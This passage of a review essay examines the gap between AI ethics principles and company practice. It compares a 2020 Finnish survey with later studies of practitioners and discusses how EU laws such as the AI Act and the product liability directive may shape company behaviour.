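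A defender of the survey could reply that Ruster and Davis studied how companies develop their own principles, while Vakkuri and colleagues were concerned with guidelines that outside bodies had published. Those guidelines stay the same when a company's values change, and a company can fall short of them. Researchers can still ask whether a company can trace its decisions or has a plan for when its software goes wrong.

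Do-Ngoc and Carmel do not deny that concerns fail to reach the finished product, and their four points describe how this happens. Other recent authors continue to find a gap:

- Cools (2025), in *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, found "a discernible gap" on transparency and explainability in 22 interviews about the BBC.
- Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice*, concluded from a review of the literature that guidelines "currently fail to impact practice".
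- Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, agreed with Ruster and Davis that putting principles into practice is a continuing process, but still described a "last mile" between a company's policies and its developers' daily work.
- *Responsible AI* (2026) also keeps the term, but attributes the gap to a conceptual error: people treat value and responsibility as a trade-off to optimise, when the tension between them needs continuing management.

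These replies support the claim that the gap exists, but the survey does little to explain it. If a company had no fallback plan, perhaps nobody had thought of one, a manager had refused to pay for it, or an earlier plan had lapsed. ECCOLA would help most in the first case, because its cards prompt developers to think about such issues. If a manager had refused to pay, ECCOLA would mainly leave a record of the refusal.

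The survey may also have missed some good practice, since its graded questions would probably not have recorded a decision like the one not to store photographs.

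## What later studies and laws show about company practice

Research since 2020 suggests that companies now know more about AI ethics and have more formal ways of dealing with it, but many developers still lack the training, time and support to do this work well. The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" is their umbrella term for work on ethics, fairness, transparency, privacy and safety.

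### Which studies the review covers

Deng and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. Each paper had to draw on interviews, surveys, workshops or similar research with people in industry, and had to concern AI rather than software in general.

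Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the papers. Another 28 used surveys, and only two used controlled experiments. The review therefore mostly shows how people described their work. It also provides little evidence about Asia, since only nine papers included participants from there.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft develops Fairlearn, one of the fairness toolkits whose growing use they report. These ties to the industry do not make the finding wrong.

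The 2020 survey is one of the 161 studies. It did not cover fairness, so Deng and colleagues are mistaken in citing it among early studies in which many participants said they had never tested for fairness.

### What has improved

The review contrasts earlier studies, mostly from before 2023, with more recent ones.

| Area | Earlier studies | Recent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work | Developers outside ethics roles can explain why these matter |
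| Fairness testing | Often absent, or a reaction to public incidents | Some companies have set procedures and start earlier in a project |
| Explainability | Teams improvised | Some companies have explicit goals, requirements and internal audits |
| Documentation | Often missing or piecemeal | More standardised, and part of some employees' performance targets |
| End users | Companies rarely involved them | Companies involve them in testing, mostly late in development |

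The change in documentation is the most relevant to the 2020 survey, in which 26% reported little or no documentation. But Deng and colleagues also found that standards differ between teams, that it is often unclear who has to keep the records, and that developers struggle to update them when models change quickly.

Most of these comparisons are between different people at different companies. Some recent studies also focused on specialists, who are more likely to have procedures to describe. For example, the review cites a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues in which practitioners who specialised in AI fairness had developed their own ways of testing for it. A study like that would leave out companies without such specialists.

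Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, at least in this group, but weaker evidence about what their companies did.

The review includes the ethical user story, a method the 2020 article recommended. The paper it cites for this method comes from the same Jyväskylä group, so the citation does not show that the industry took up the advice independently.

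### What still gets in the way

More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that people lacked the knowledge or training for responsible AI work. Some people misused the available tools as a result. In one 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one measured.

More than 120 papers also reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of people, time and money, and some practitioners burned out. Startups had more trouble than large technology companies. More than 100 papers described tools and guidelines as too abstract for daily use.

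These counts show that the explanations for the gap between principles and practice are compatible, since developers can lack both a usable method and a manager who will pay for the time to use it. Because the counts cover the whole period, they do not show whether the barriers have shrunk.

A developer who did not know in 2020 who was liable for harm might find the question even harder to answer today if another company trained the model. Companies increasingly build products on other companies' models and data, and each company sees only part of the system. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the point beyond which a company cannot see who made which decision an "accountability horizon".

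Deng and colleagues warn that most of their studies concern older kinds of machine learning. It is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or to the companies developing the most advanced models.

### What practitioners reported in 2024

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people from 43 countries in August and September 2024. They recruited 276 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and 138 through online forums and social media. Of these respondents, 307 had experience developing AI and held one of the job roles the researchers wanted to compare.

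Most of these 307 respondents were at least "somewhat familiar" with each of nine AI ethics principles. The share was highest for privacy (92%), followed by transparency (89%) and accountability (88%), and lowest for democracy and the rule of law (76%). Fewer, about 60%, were at least somewhat familiar with each of the laws and official frameworks in the survey, such as the EU's AI Act. Among the other 107 respondents, 81% were familiar with privacy and 58% with democracy and the rule of law.

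When Baldwin and colleagues asked the experienced group how often they considered ethics principles in their work, 68% answered "often" or "always" and 12% "rarely" or "never". Among managers, 92% said they considered them at least occasionally, compared with 85% of developers and 75% of requirements analysts, who specify what a system has to do. Information security staff were the least familiar with most principles, yet 92% said they considered some of them. They may have been thinking mainly of privacy, which is part of their job.

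The managers' answers come closest to measuring company practice:

- 60% said their company trained employees in AI ethics, and 60% said it had put ethics guidelines into effect.
- 55% said it had set up an ethics committee.
- 52% said it regularly audited its AI systems for compliance with ethics requirements.

In 2020 Vakkuri and colleagues warned against handing ethics over to a high-level committee. Few of these companies seem to have relied on a committee alone. Of the managers, 64% named the development team as responsible for following the principles, 64% named upper management and 43% named a committee. They could name more than one group.

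Among the requirements analysts, 56% said they always or often included ethics principles in their documents. This practice resembles the 2020 advice to treat ethics as a software requirement. Most analysts thought such requirements improved a project's results, but 29% thought they hindered the project.

Regional differences are harder to interpret because only about 60 managers answered, so each regional figure is based on a small group. North American managers were the most likely to report an ethics committee (57%), while European managers were more likely to report guidelines (64%). Managers elsewhere most often reported audits (87%). Privacy was a priority for 89% of European requirements analysts, but the reported percentages imply that this was eight people out of nine.

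The respondents also described their own behaviour, and people may exaggerate how often they think about ethics. To limit this, Baldwin and colleagues did not mention ethics when recruiting participants. They also removed answers that seemed AI-generated, but acknowledged that some may have remained.

### Earlier and smaller studies

Pant, Hoda and colleagues surveyed 100 AI practitioners between October 2022 and February 2023 for *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2023). Of these, 13% were very familiar with AI ethics, 41% reasonably familiar and 33% somewhat familiar. Most (71%) had worked on AI for two years or less.

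In the survey of 100 practitioners by Pant and colleagues, workplace rules and policies were the most common reason for knowing about AI ethics. They made up 23% of all the reasons given, and respondents could give several. The published percentages fit a total of 272 reasons, 63 of them workplace rules, so about 63 of the 100 respondents gave this reason. Company rules therefore seem to reach many practitioners. Respondents also named time and cost as obstacles, and one pointed out that ethical work could extend a schedule even though the software would run without it.

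Pant and colleagues also describe an earlier study of how companies turned principles into practice, based on 22 interviews and two focus groups. Participants knew privacy better than any other principle and discussed it at length.

Teixeira da Silva and Seno (2023) questioned 11 people at six companies in Brazil for *Ethics in AI*. They based their questionnaire on the Jyväskylä team's framework but narrowed "responsibility" to professional ethics, such as following a code. Six said they followed their company's own ethical guidelines, one followed another organisation's code and four followed none. Three of those four did not know of any code of ethics for software development.

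The sample is too small to describe Brazilian companies in general, but it reveals a weakness in the 2020 survey, which had only one respondent at most companies. At one company in the sample, the AI analyst said the company used its own code, the project manager said it used Google's, and the data engineer said they followed no code and knew of none. If colleagues often disagree this much, some of the survey's company figures depended on who answered.

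The Brazilian respondents' answers also changed with the type of question. They rated the importance of analysing a system's risks at 8.9 out of 10 on average, but none mentioned it in response to an open question about their main concerns. The Jyväskylä team had likewise found that companies looked better in their graded answers than in their open ones.

### How far the results compare with 2020

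| Study | Respondents | Fieldwork | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vakkuri and colleagues | 249 people at 211 companies | By early 2020 | Practices and views on responsibility |
| Pant and colleagues | 100 people | 2022–2023 | Awareness and obstacles |
| Teixeira da Silva and Seno | 11 people at six companies | By 2023 | Codes of ethics and practices |
| Baldwin and colleagues | 414 people | 2024 | Familiarity and reported practices |

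None of the later surveys repeated the 2020 questions with a comparable sample. For example, the 68% of respondents who often or always considered ethics in 2024 cannot be compared with the 48% of companies that had a fallback plan in 2020, because a developer can often consider ethics at a company that has no fallback plan.

The 2020 survey was conducted mainly through interviews, and its sample was largely Finnish. The two larger later surveys took place online and recruited mostly through Prolific, and nearly half of the 2024 respondents worked in North America.

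In 2020, companies with and without AI gave similar answers about their practices. In 2024, respondents who had developed AI knew more than the others about ethics principles and much more about the related laws and frameworks. This rough comparison suggests that AI developers may have gained knowledge specific to AI since 2020. The gap could also have existed in 2020, because the earlier article reports no graded question about familiarity with guidelines that would have shown it.

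### What the law now requires

In 2020 Vakkuri and colleagues wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already forced companies to act on data. The EU has since adopted laws on other themes in the survey.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, including those used in recruitment. Companies that supply these systems must prepare technical documentation, make sure the systems keep logs, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Most of these requirements were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

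The AI Act does not settle who must pay for damage. A revised EU directive on product liability covers part of this question by treating software as a product, so people harmed by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

These duties matter for the 43% of respondents in 2020 who thought it enough to document what regulations require, since companies that do only the legal minimum have to do more when the law requires more. The studies described here cannot show whether companies have done more, because the researchers finished collecting evidence by August 2025, before the high-risk duties were due to start.

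### Whether legal duties change practice

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to laws before the laws take effect. Practitioners told researchers that they used the prospect of regulation to persuade managers to pay for responsible AI work, and Deng and colleagues concluded that this prospect often led companies to write policies and create specialist roles. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university AI research institute, also describes regulation as an important incentive for companies to prioritize AI ethics.

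Privacy was the best-known principle in both of the larger later surveys, and practitioners ranked it first in all four of the review's studies that compared priorities. Binding laws also covered privacy before they covered most other AI ethics principles. This fits the idea that law changes what developers pay attention to, although privacy is also an older and more familiar concern than principles such as explainability.

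Baldwin and colleagues found that people who knew more about laws and official frameworks also considered ethics more often. Each additional point of familiarity on a five-point scale was associated with a score about a third of a point higher for how often they did so. The researchers concluded that such knowledge "drives ethical practice", but they found only a correlation. People who already care about ethics may read more about the law, or an employer may encourage both.

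The European results also complicate the argument, because knowing a law does not necessarily bring broader knowledge of ethics. Europeans knew the AI Act best, yet on average they were the least familiar with every ethics principle except privacy.

Legal duties can also have little effect on daily work. Studies in finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or expertise to do it. In Brazil, where a data protection law requires companies to store data securely, only half of the answers about data security described measures to restrict access. Only one of the 11 respondents mentioned the law.

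Deng and colleagues therefore warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates the documents and committees that a law requires without changing its decisions. They compare this with how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Personnel departments introduced formal procedures, and courts treated these as evidence of good faith even where little else had changed. They suggest that laws should require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found.

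No study described here examined how companies that do only what is mandatory responded when the requirements grew. Such companies may be the most likely to comply only on paper. An answer in the 2024 survey illustrates this risk. One AI researcher, asked about the ethics statements that accompany research papers, replied, "Honestly I lie", and described reusing the same two sentences to say that the work posed no risk.
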